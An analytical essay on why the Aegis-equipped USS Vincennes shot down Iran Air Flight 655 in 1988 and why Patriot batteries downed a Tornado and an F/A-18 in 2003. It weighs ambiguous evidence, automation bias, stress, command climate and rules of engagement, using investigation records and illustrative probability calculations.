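# Why Automated Air-Defense Crews Shot Down the Wrong Aircraft: Competing Explanations and the Problem of Hindsight

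## The shootdowns and the explanations offered for them

On 3 July 1988, near the Strait of Hormuz, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew mistook for an Iranian fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The military term for the 2003 losses is fratricide, which means killing or shooting down one's own or allied forces.

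Both weapons were highly automated, and in both cases someone with a stake in the matter said afterwards that the equipment had worked. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis, the combat system of the Vincennes, had performed as designed. A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews the same about Patriot. If the equipment worked, suspicion falls on the crew, and the usual verdict is operator error, meaning that a wrong act or omission by the crew caused the shootdown. This finding does not by itself imply guilt, and it explains little because it leaves open why trained people made that mistake on that day.

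### What Aegis and Patriot do

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles into one system. Its operators sit in the combat information center (CIC), the room where a warship's crew reads sensor data and directs engagements. When the radar detects something, the computer opens a track, which is a numbered contact with a label such as unknown, hostile or friendly. The computer follows the contact, calculates its course, speed and altitude, and shares the track with other ships over a data link.

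It also sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries by radio, which an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Mode II is military, while civil and military aircraft share Mode III. The Vincennes sent these queries once a minute. An operator who selected a track could read all these values on a small display at his console. The captain and his senior officers also had four large screens that mapped the contacts but could not show altitude in real time.

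Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. In his endorsement, the written review in which a senior commander may approve, change or reject an investigation's opinions, Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do this and that the decision remained a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one either. The computer did label some tracks by rule, and one rule in place on 3 July would have marked tracks at very high altitude and 1,150 knots or more as assumed enemies. Flight 655 was climbing at less than 400 knots, so that rule did not apply, and a man at a console gave the flight its first label.

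Firing also required human action. Only the captain and the tactical action officer, a senior officer on watch in the CIC, could release weapons, and other crew members then had to press more buttons to launch them.

Patriot is a land-based system. Each battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and reports to a battalion headquarters. More of the judgment is automated here. The software classifies a track from its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it responds to IFF. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery directly.

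Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the system's two operating modes, drawing on more than 35 years of experience with it, much of that time as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight, and must add information the radar cannot supply, such as outside information about who is flying nearby.

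The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s meant for nuclear war. When Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode. But engagements against ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for a person to manage step by step, so after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on automatic operation. SpaceNews reported that, according to the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, most of Patriot's operation was autonomous by 2003.

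The word "automation" therefore covers two divisions of labor, and an explanation that suits one may not suit the other. On the Vincennes, the crew identified the aircraft using measurements from the machine. In a Patriot battery, the system made the initial identification and the crew had to decide whether to doubt it.

### 3 July 1988

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US investigation. His team combined testimony with the cruiser's data tapes, which analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, copied with almost no loss. The team had no flight recorder, wreckage or passenger list from Iran, so its chronology relies on American evidence. Some times from the tapes are exact to the second, but those based on memory are approximate. Cox (2018), the US Navy's chief historian, notes in his narrative *The Fog of War* that Iranians still believe the shootdown was deliberate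 and a war crime.

The Iran-Iraq war had by then spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf, and US warships had escorted tankers there since 1987. In May 1987 Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. In April 1988 US and Iranian forces fought in much the same waters where Flight 655 would come down. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft.

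On the morning of 3 July the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships, and the Vincennes was ordered north to investigate. At about 0615 Greenwich time the cruiser's helicopter reported fire from one group of boats. Both ships closed in. Two boats turned toward them, and Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes asked for and received permission to fire. The Vincennes opened fire at 0643 and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 0647 Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on a route that led toward the ships.

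The ranges and altitudes below are those that the ship's own system held, as the US Department of Defense reconstructed them.

| Time (Z) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0649 | 40 | 4,000 | First warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | Warnings begin on the international distress frequency; an operator reports a possible F-14; a forward gun jams |
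| 0651 | 28 | 7,000 | Rogers's ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire and has the fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate USS Sides gives the last warning on the international frequency; Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 | about 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
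| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship, the second a second later |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft as a possible threat. His superior, the commander of Joint Task Force Middle East, had agreed to the plan to fire at 20 miles, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Rogers waited at 20 miles because the ship had detected no electronic emissions matching a fighter's. His crew wrongly told him that the aircraft was an F-14 and, near the end, that it was descending.

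The tapes show Flight 655 climbing continuously and answering IFF only in Mode III. It was inside its 20-mile-wide airway, a little over three miles from the center line. Its pilot never answered the warnings, and nobody knows whether he heard them. At 0719Z the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. Later that day the task force learned that an Iranian airliner was overdue at Dubai.

### The Patriot events of 2003

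The first aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) puts the time at 2348 on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, and had just begun its descent toward Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile struck it at 17,938 feet. The pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

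On 24 March, the radar of another Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the battery's radar. There were no American casualties, according to the US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

The Navy lost its F/A-18C Hornet at about 11:45 p.m. Iraq time on 2 April, according to a Central Command announcement carried by PBS (2003). The single-seat jet, from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, was on a bombing run near Karbala, 50 miles south of Baghdad. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* recounts conflicting early reports about whose fire had hit him. A military investigation concluded that Patriot missiles were responsible, but the findings came out more than 20 months after the shootdown, as Ricks (2004) reported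 in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* credits Patriot with destroying nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same campaign, which makes two fratricides in eleven engagements, the proportion Hawley also gives. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so the risk to a friendly flight was roughly two in 41,000. Neither figure measures how often a crew faced a misleading track and held fire, which would be more useful to know.

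### Five explanations

Investigators and later commentators have offered five main explanations for one or more of these events.

- Ambiguous evidence: before the missiles left, the information in front of the crew truly pointed both ways, so that a competent crew could have fired.
- Automation bias: the crew accepted an automated system's output in place of its own check, and so missed or discounted contrary evidence within reach.
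- Combat stress: danger, noise and lack of time distorted what the crew perceived, in the marked case through scenario fulfillment, the misreading of incoming data so that they fit a situation one already expects.
- Aggressive command: a captain who went looking for a fight, or a command climate that favored quick firing, brought the crew to a point where a mistake was likely.
- Permissive rules of engagement (ROE): the orders that state when, and on what evidence, a force may fire asked for too little proof.

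Several of these explanations can be true together. A crew under stress may rely more on its displays, and loose rules may do no harm until a doubtful track appears. But each explanation implies different evidence in the record. Automation bias in its simple form requires a machine that was wrong and a crew that followed it, and the Vincennes's computer had the correct altitude throughout. If the evidence was truly ambiguous, there may have been no error for the other explanations to account for. The explanations also call for different remedies, since new displays will not restrain an aggressive captain and a stricter rule is of limited help to a crew that has misread its instruments.

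### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Everyone who now judges these crews knows what the missiles hit, and that knowledge can distort their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias leads people to judge an outcome more foreseeable than it was because they know it happened. Outcome bias leads them to rate a decision by how it turned out rather than by what people knew when it was made.

Suppose a woman leaves home two hours before a flight, by a road that is clear nine days in ten. A truck overturns and she misses the plane. Her brother says she should have seen it coming, because that road is always jammed. Knowing what happened, he overestimates how likely a delay was, which is hindsight bias. Her sister agrees that the road is clear nine days in ten but still calls the plan bad, though she would have called it sensible if the truck had not overturned. This is outcome bias. Traffic records might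 correct the brother, but they will not change the sister's judgment, because she already accepts what they show.

Hindsight bias makes the airliner seem easier to recognize on the Vincennes's displays on 3 July than it was. Outcome bias leads reviewers to fault the decision to fire because 290 people died, when they would have praised the same decision if the aircraft had been an attacking F-14. Even after allowing for both biases, reviewers can fairly criticize a decision that was poor given what the crew knew or could have learned by glancing at a console.

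### Four questions

To judge between the explanations without leaning on the outcome, one can put the same four questions to each.

An explanation should fit the recorded data. The Vincennes tapes recorded the aircraft's position, altitude and IFF replies, along with many of the buttons that operators pressed. Analysts could not extract the console actions of the captain, the tactical action officer or the officer who advised the captain on the air threat, so what those men had called up on their displays is known only from testimony. For the Tornado, the RAF's Board of Inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. Where a tape conflicts with someone's memory, the tape is better evidence of what the system held, though it cannot establish what the person believed he saw.

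*Would removing the factor have changed the result?* A fault can be real, even shameful, and still make no difference to the outcome. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been an assumed hostile and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about what would have happened, made by a senior officer of the service under scrutiny, and it needs support from the record like any other claim.

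One test of an explanation is whether it separates crews that fired from crews that did not. The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and her crew tracked the same aircraft. Her captain rated it a non-threat, according to the US Department of Defense; Cox writes that he took it for a civilian airliner. Sides is the closest thing to a control in this case, but the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was heading toward the Vincennes and only crossing ahead of Sides, and Sides was not in a gunfight. A factor that affected every ship in the Gulf equally cannot explain why the Vincennes crew fired, though it may explain why such accidents happen at all.

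The best evidence that a shootdown could have been foreseen is a document written before it, because hindsight can't have shaped what it says. On 8 June 1988, 25 days before the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai obeyed a US warship's order to turn and nearly hit another airliner. The danger of mixing naval warnings with civil traffic was therefore already on record. For Patriot, Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the pitfalls of automation in air defense. He says a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him after 2003 that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This claim calls for some caution, since the paper was unpublished and the account comes from Hawley himself. Nobody seems to have counted the warnings from those years that were not followed by an accident.

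## How ambiguous the evidence was before the missiles were fired

Most of what the Vincennes crew could observe fit an attacking fighter and a climbing airliner almost equally well. But the two reports that most strongly suggested a fighter were false, and the ship's own consoles held the data to correct them. The fullest defense of the crew, that the evidence was ambiguous enough for a careful crew to have fired too, is therefore only partly right. If it were entirely right, there might be little left for the other explanations to explain.

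### What the crew could observe

Flight 655 took off from an airfield that fighters and airliners shared. According to the US Department of Defense, the schedule for 3 July listed ten civil departures, and Iranian F-14s had flown a patrol from the field on each of the previous eight days. Three of the last four patrols had begun at 0700Z, and the airliner took off at 0647Z. Eleven F-4 fighters had also taken off from the field during the April fighting. US ships were in a gunfight when the unidentified aircraft flew toward them, so it deserved attention.

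The aircraft's course was weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. It flew almost straight at the Vincennes, as an attacker would, but any airliner on the airway to Dubai would have done the same, because the cruiser had maneuvered to within a mile of the airway's center line.

The late departure was also weak evidence, because airliners often leave late and fighters follow no published timetable. The Navy had first sent commercial flight times to its ships in the Gulf on 28 June. The list showed Flight 655 leaving at 0620Z on Sundays and Tuesdays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The identification supervisor checked the list when the track appeared. Cox writes that the supervisor found no such flight, and blames the darkness in the CIC, a time-zone difference and the 27-minute delay.

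Rogers also testified that airliners normally flew exactly along the center line of an airway, while this aircraft was three to four miles off it. It was still well inside the airway, but that did not prove it was civilian, because airways covered at least half the Gulf and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed them. Flight 655's speed of about 380 knots was also inconclusive, since an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

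Rogers gave more weight to the pilot's silence. The investigators counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The Navy's briefing for ships entering the Gulf had told crews that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with his climb and with air traffic control to listen to the international frequency. They added that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Ghasemi (2004), in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, writes that the pilot was speaking English to the controllers at Bandar Abbas seconds before the launch. The Vincennes' only radio for civil frequencies was tuned to the distress channel.

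The absence of radar emissions was consistent with either an F-14 or an airliner. A fighter would often have its radar on, which is why Rogers waited at 20 miles, but an F-14 could approach with its radar off. An Airbus carries a weather radar, though the investigators judged that the ship's receivers had only a marginal chance of detecting it from that angle.

The aircraft's Mode III replies, position inside an airway and steady climb suggested that it was civilian. Mode III proved little, since Iranian military aircraft had used it too. The climb was better evidence, because a crew would expect an attacker to descend. But standing orders warned that a suicide attacker would most likely appear to be operating normally until the moment of attack. A crew that took this literally could never conclude from normal behavior that an aircraft was harmless.

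### How a parked aircraft became an F-14

The ambiguity so far lay in the world outside the ship. The F-14 label came from inside it.

The computer sent IFF queries automatically and assigned the replies to individual tracks. The identification supervisor could also send queries by hand, using a separate panel that displayed any reply from an area he set with a range gate. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway, which put the gate over the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and he left that selection in place for almost 90 seconds. The gate did not move with the aircraft, so the panel was still picking up replies from the airfield as the airliner flew toward the ship.

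That morning, layers of air near the sea surface trapped radio waves and carried them much farther than usual, an effect called ducting. A military aircraft on the ground could therefore have answered a query from a ship more than 30 miles away. The panel showed a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14.

This is the investigators' reconstruction, and they never established which aircraft had replied. But the data tapes contain only Mode III replies from Flight 655, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped with Mode II. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track information around the CIC, said he queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only Mode III, but the aircraft's label did not change.

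The F-14 identification had a second source, which was no more certain. Several men believed they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report an F-14. The operator there denied saying so. Fogarty thought the room had probably raised the alert anyway, but General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, qualified that finding in his endorsement of Fogarty's report.

The displays made it harder to judge the aircraft's flight path correctly. The large screens did not show altitude, so anyone who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to compare successive numbers on his own console. The screen in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser showed the airway as a single line, without showing its width. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe recommended that the large screens mark contacts as ascending or descending.

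A careful crew could have overcome both problems in seconds. Poor displays make an error more likely, but the evidence they obscured was still available.

### The climb on tape and the descent in memory

For most of the engagement the crew knew the aircraft was climbing, or at least read out altitudes that showed it. The ship's taped radio warnings gave the altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 06:52. According to the investigators, the figures that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05.

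The men's later recollections differ widely from the tapes.

| Crew member | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude he recalled (feet) | Altitude in the ship's system (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air tracker | 25 | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 | 10,300 | 9,200 |
| Air controller | 15 | 7,700 | 11,000 |
| Tactical information coordinator | 10 | 10,000, falling | 12,950 |
| Air tracker | 10 | 7,800 | 12,950 |

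The altitudes recalled for the early part of the flight are too high and those for the later part too low, so together they describe a descent when the aircraft was climbing. Several accounts give a figure of 7,800 feet. Flight 655 did fall through that altitude, but about 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Investigators matched one man's memory to that moment. Others may have made the same mistake or picked up the number from one another, since the ship's message that evening reported 7,800 feet and descending, and interviews did not begin until 6 July.

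This explains some of the testimony, but not what the coordinator called out before the launch. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or had swapped the two figures on his readout. This is plausible because at the start of 0654 the aircraft was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, so its range in miles nearly equaled its altitude in thousands of feet, and only the range was falling. Crist preferred a psychological explanation, scenario fulfillment, but neither man could prove his account.

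### The reused track number

Rogers did not accept that his crew had simply misread the data. He asked how five people at five consoles could have seen something the tapes did not support. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposed a technical answer, that the crew had been looking at a different aircraft. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) summarizes the argument.

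When the airliner first appeared, the Vincennes shared it over the data link as track 4474, while the Sides shared it as 4131. The computers correctly combined the two tracks and kept the number 4131. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester used the number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the southeast. According to Dotterway, this was a descending American A-6. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up 4474, thinking it was still the unknown aircraft, would have read the altitude of the wrong plane.

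Cox presents this story as fact, and adds that Rogers himself asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The investigators' timeline does not include this exchange, and according to Roberts the ship did not record its internal voice circuits. The evidence for the theory also comes largely from interested parties. Dotterway used data supplied by Rogers and his crew, and Roberts was her thesis adviser. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper based on the unclassified Fogarty data, calls the mix-up only one possible explanation.

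The tapes lend this theory some support. Two crew members recalled the unknown aircraft flying at 445 and 450 knots. Flight 655 never approached that speed, but the system recorded the distant jet at 448. Fogarty found that no two aircraft held the same number at once, but this does not quite rule out the theory, which requires only that the number referred to different aircraft at different times.

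Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. The timeline records one operator selecting 4474 for five seconds during the minute 06:52. The number left the system 40 seconds later, by 06:53:44 at the latest, which is about when the false reports to Rogers began. The distant jet was also 110 miles away, while the coordinator remembered calling out altitudes at 11, 10 and 9 miles. The theory might explain a mistaken glance during 06:52, but it does not explain the reports Rogers heard just before he fired very well. But nobody can rule it out without the console records of Rogers and his two senior officers.

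### USS Sides and the men who suspected an airliner

The frigate Sides had less capable equipment than the Vincennes, but its crew saw the same aircraft climb. Its operators recalled IFF codes close to 6760, the airliner's actual code. One of them judged the aircraft to be the "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for this regular service. He and a colleague said they told their tactical action officer, who did not remember being told.

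Cox writes that the captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, also tested the contact by having his missile radar pointed at it to see whether it would react. Military aircraft often carry receivers that warn of such a radar, and airliners normally do not. The aircraft flew on without reacting. Rogers gave a similar order at 20 miles, but an operator on the Vincennes pressed the request button more than 20 times without result because another officer had not completed the authorization. The system assigned a radar to the target only after Rogers had turned the firing key. His crew lost a chance to gather evidence, although a lack of reaction would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian.

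Carlson's judgment was less decisive than later accounts suggest. The investigators recorded that he rated the aircraft a non-threat for four reasons: how close it would pass to Sides, the F-14's capability against ships, the lack of radar emissions, and precedent. The distance applied only to his own ship, and the F-14's capability would have been just as relevant if the aircraft had been a fighter. Cox, writing 30 years later, reports that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner, which is a stronger conclusion than that it was no threat to Sides. Cox adds that Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had the better picture.

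The men on Sides also gave their statements after they knew what the missiles had hit, so they may have been less certain at the time of the shootdown. However, their statements about the climb and the code match the Vincennes's tapes.

An officer in the CIC of the Vincennes had doubts too. At about 0651, about three minutes before the launch, he saw the track rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and his air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The evidence left room for doubt, and at least one man on the ship had read it correctly.

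### Whether the errors mattered

Both senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report upheld Rogers's decision to fire, but they disagreed about the false reports. Crist wrote on 5 August that the last report, that the aircraft was descending rapidly toward the ship, may have been pivotal. He faulted the air-warfare adviser for passing it on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

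Crowe, writing 13 days later, thought that none of the errors was critical. He argued that an attacker could send Mode III or nothing at all, so the absence of Mode II would have proved little. He also argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have dived on the ship. He attributed the decision to the gunfight, the airfield, the closing course, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. All of those facts were also true of an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas that morning. Fogarty's own opinion is closer to Crist's, in that he thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system.

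A worked example shows what each position has to assume. *The figures are illustrative; nobody measured them.* Suppose that before any warnings went out, the odds that the aircraft was hostile rather than civil were 1 to 20. Each new report changes those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is civil. Let the ratio be 2 for no reply to the warnings, 20 for a Mode II reply and 10 for a descent. Bayes' rule multiplies them:

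1/20 × 2 × 20 × 10 = 20, or odds of 20 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile.

| Reports the captain counts | Odds, hostile to civil | Probability hostile |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| No reply, descent | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| No reply, Mode II | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| No reply, Mode II, descent | 20 to 1 | 95% |

With these figures, a captain who believes all three reports is almost sure that he faces an attacker. If he hears only the true report, and not the two false ones, he should think the aircraft is probably civil.

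Even the 95% is too high, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each report arose independently of the others. If a crew wrongly reports a descent for one airliner in 20 and correctly reports it for half of all attackers, the ratio is 10. But a crew that has just heard "F-14" expects a descent and may report one by mistake more often, perhaps for one airliner in four. The ratio then drops to 2 and the final probability to 80%. If the label alone had produced the report of descent, the probability would stay at 67%.

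Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. One man who reported hearing of a large drop in altitude had no altitude readout on his console. If all four were relying on one observation, their agreement added little evidence of a descent.

Probability alone does not tell a captain when to fire, because the costs of the two possible mistakes differ. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, and L the number of crew deaths to expect if he lets a real attack through. Holding fire then costs p × L lives on average, while firing costs (1 − p) × 290. Firing costs fewer lives only when

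p > 290 / (290 + L).

If L is 37, the captain should be at least 89% sure before he fires. If L is 400, close to the whole crew of a cruiser, 42% is enough. L should also allow for the chance that the ship's close-range defenses stop the attack. The rule counts every life equally, which a navy might not, and it uses a death toll that nobody on the Vincennes knew.

Firing meets both thresholds at 95% but neither at 9%, where L would have to exceed 2,900 for firing to make sense. If only the Mode II report or only the descent report is false, whether firing makes sense depends on how much damage the captain expects.

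With L at 400, Crowe's view that the errors did not matter holds only if the aircraft was at least 27% likely to be hostile before it ignored any warnings. With L at 37, that figure rises to 80%. Both figures are high for an airfield with ten civil departures that day, and a fighter on patrol is not necessarily attacking. The gunfight and the recent warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend did raise the odds, and someone who gives them great weight can reach 27%. But the calculation leaves out the Mode III replies and the climb, and a captain who had received that evidence correctly would have needed even higher starting odds. Crist's view is more plausible, at least for the two false reports taken together.

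### False alarms over Iraq

The Patriot crews of 2003 faced a clearer case of the same base-rate problem, since they were searching for a small number of missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Defense Science Board compared the campaign's 41,000 sorties with its nine ballistic missile attacks and calculated a ratio of roughly 4,000 friendly objects to every hostile one.

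Suppose the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in every 5,000 sorties, which means it is correct 99.98% of the time. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about eight false alarms. If it also detected all nine real missiles, the crews would see about 17 alarms, and nearly half of them would be false.

The calculation assumes that every sortie passed within view of a Patriot radar, that each carried the same risk, and that each attack involved one missile. But many flights never came near a battery, so the error rate for those that did may have been higher. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. It would be nine in ten at one error per 500 sorties, but fewer than one in ten at one error per 50,000.

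The number of real missiles matters just as much. According to Brookings, the Army deployed Patriot expecting heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same 41,000 sorties, the same eight false alarms would have made up less than 1% of all alarms. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been right almost every time under the heavy attacks he had prepared for, but with the actual count of nine missiles he would have been wrong nearly half the time. The odds may have been worse for the Tornado, because Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile and the count of nine covers only ballistic missiles.

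When the odds are even, a crew needs a second source of information before it fires. The battery that shot down the Tornado had few other sources. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through another battery and lacked broader information about which aircraft were nearby. The IFF check also failed. Much of the information that could have identified the Tornado never reached the people who needed it, whereas the Vincennes crew overlooked contrary evidence on their consoles.

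## Automation bias

Army human-factors researchers blamed the 2003 shootdowns partly on automation bias. That explanation is right only if the system was wrong, the crew could have obtained evidence of the error in the time available, and the crew failed to use it. Before both shootdowns, Patriot reported a missile that was not there. The dispute is mostly about what contrary evidence the crews could have used.

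In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguish two forms of the bias. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the kind that would apply to Patriot, the person follows a wrong instruction from the system. Citing a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, they write that affected users monitor the system and the task less closely. In severe cases, people prefer the system's recommendation even when they have contradictory evidence. Stress, workload and lack of time can strengthen or weaken the effect.

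Research of this kind makes automation bias plausible for any crew, but it cannot establish that the bias caused a particular launch, because an operator who checks a wrong classification and agrees with it presses the same button as one who never checks.

### The Tornado

The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry. As the aircraft began to descend, its flight profile met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated a missile coming directly toward them.

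The battery then queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, was working. The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested the transponder before engine start, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, perhaps because the battery had no direct link to battalion headquarters. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

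The Board named eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They were too broad for the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice with false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | Without its communications equipment, the battery lacked the wider air picture |
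| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | Return procedures did not allow for the positions of Patriot batteries |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

The list includes neither automation bias nor crew error. Only the entry on doctrine and training concerns how the crew treated the system's output, and in that entry the Board criticized what the Army had taught.

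Some factors mattered more than others. The Board thought a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, so a working transponder would probably have saved the aircraft. The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less, because if a power failure disabled the whole transponder, there would have been no Mode 1 reply to receive even with the codes.

Officials emphasized different parts of this chain. British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft. US Central Command traced that misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

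Knowing that Iraq had no aircraft in the sky would not have helped the crew much, because their screen showed a missile. This weakens the argument that Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of Patriot, made in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that with the Iraqi air force grounded there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane.

Better evidence existed. The Board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft without working IFF, but without the missing equipment they couldn't see most of that picture. The crew could also have watched the track for longer, and the Board judged that the system would probably then have reclassified it as the flight path changed. Waiting required no extra equipment, so this is the best support for automation bias in the Tornado case, although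 waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

### The F/A-18

The second shootdown followed an attempt to give people more control. According to Hawley, Patriot units put their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track.

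The battalion involved already had reason to doubt what its screens showed. In *Blue On Blue*, the television reporter Riggs (2004) describes repeated false missile tracks at the battalion he accompanied in Kuwait. Before the invasion, he saw a Raytheon employee burst into its operations center shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers told him they had come close to firing at a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon, whose trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks before the war, but the Army later conceded in an internal briefing that Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait had not received this information.

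Accounts of the launch differ. According to the Central Command summary that Ricks reported, one battery mistook Lieutenant White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which labeled its path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The operators at all three places grew more confident with each report, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain what had caused the mistake.

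Hawley gives a different sequence of events. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command center ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

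Riggs's sources, most of them unnamed, support part of each account. They said the jet itself appeared as a missile and that the order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch.

In Central Command's account, operators at three sites accepted a wrong label and one group ordered a launch because of it, which fits automation bias fairly well. In Hawley's account, the director had not yet decided to fire. He misjudged what the system would do next while trying to keep the decision under human control. Poor training or a confusing design would explain that mistake better than too much trust in a classification.

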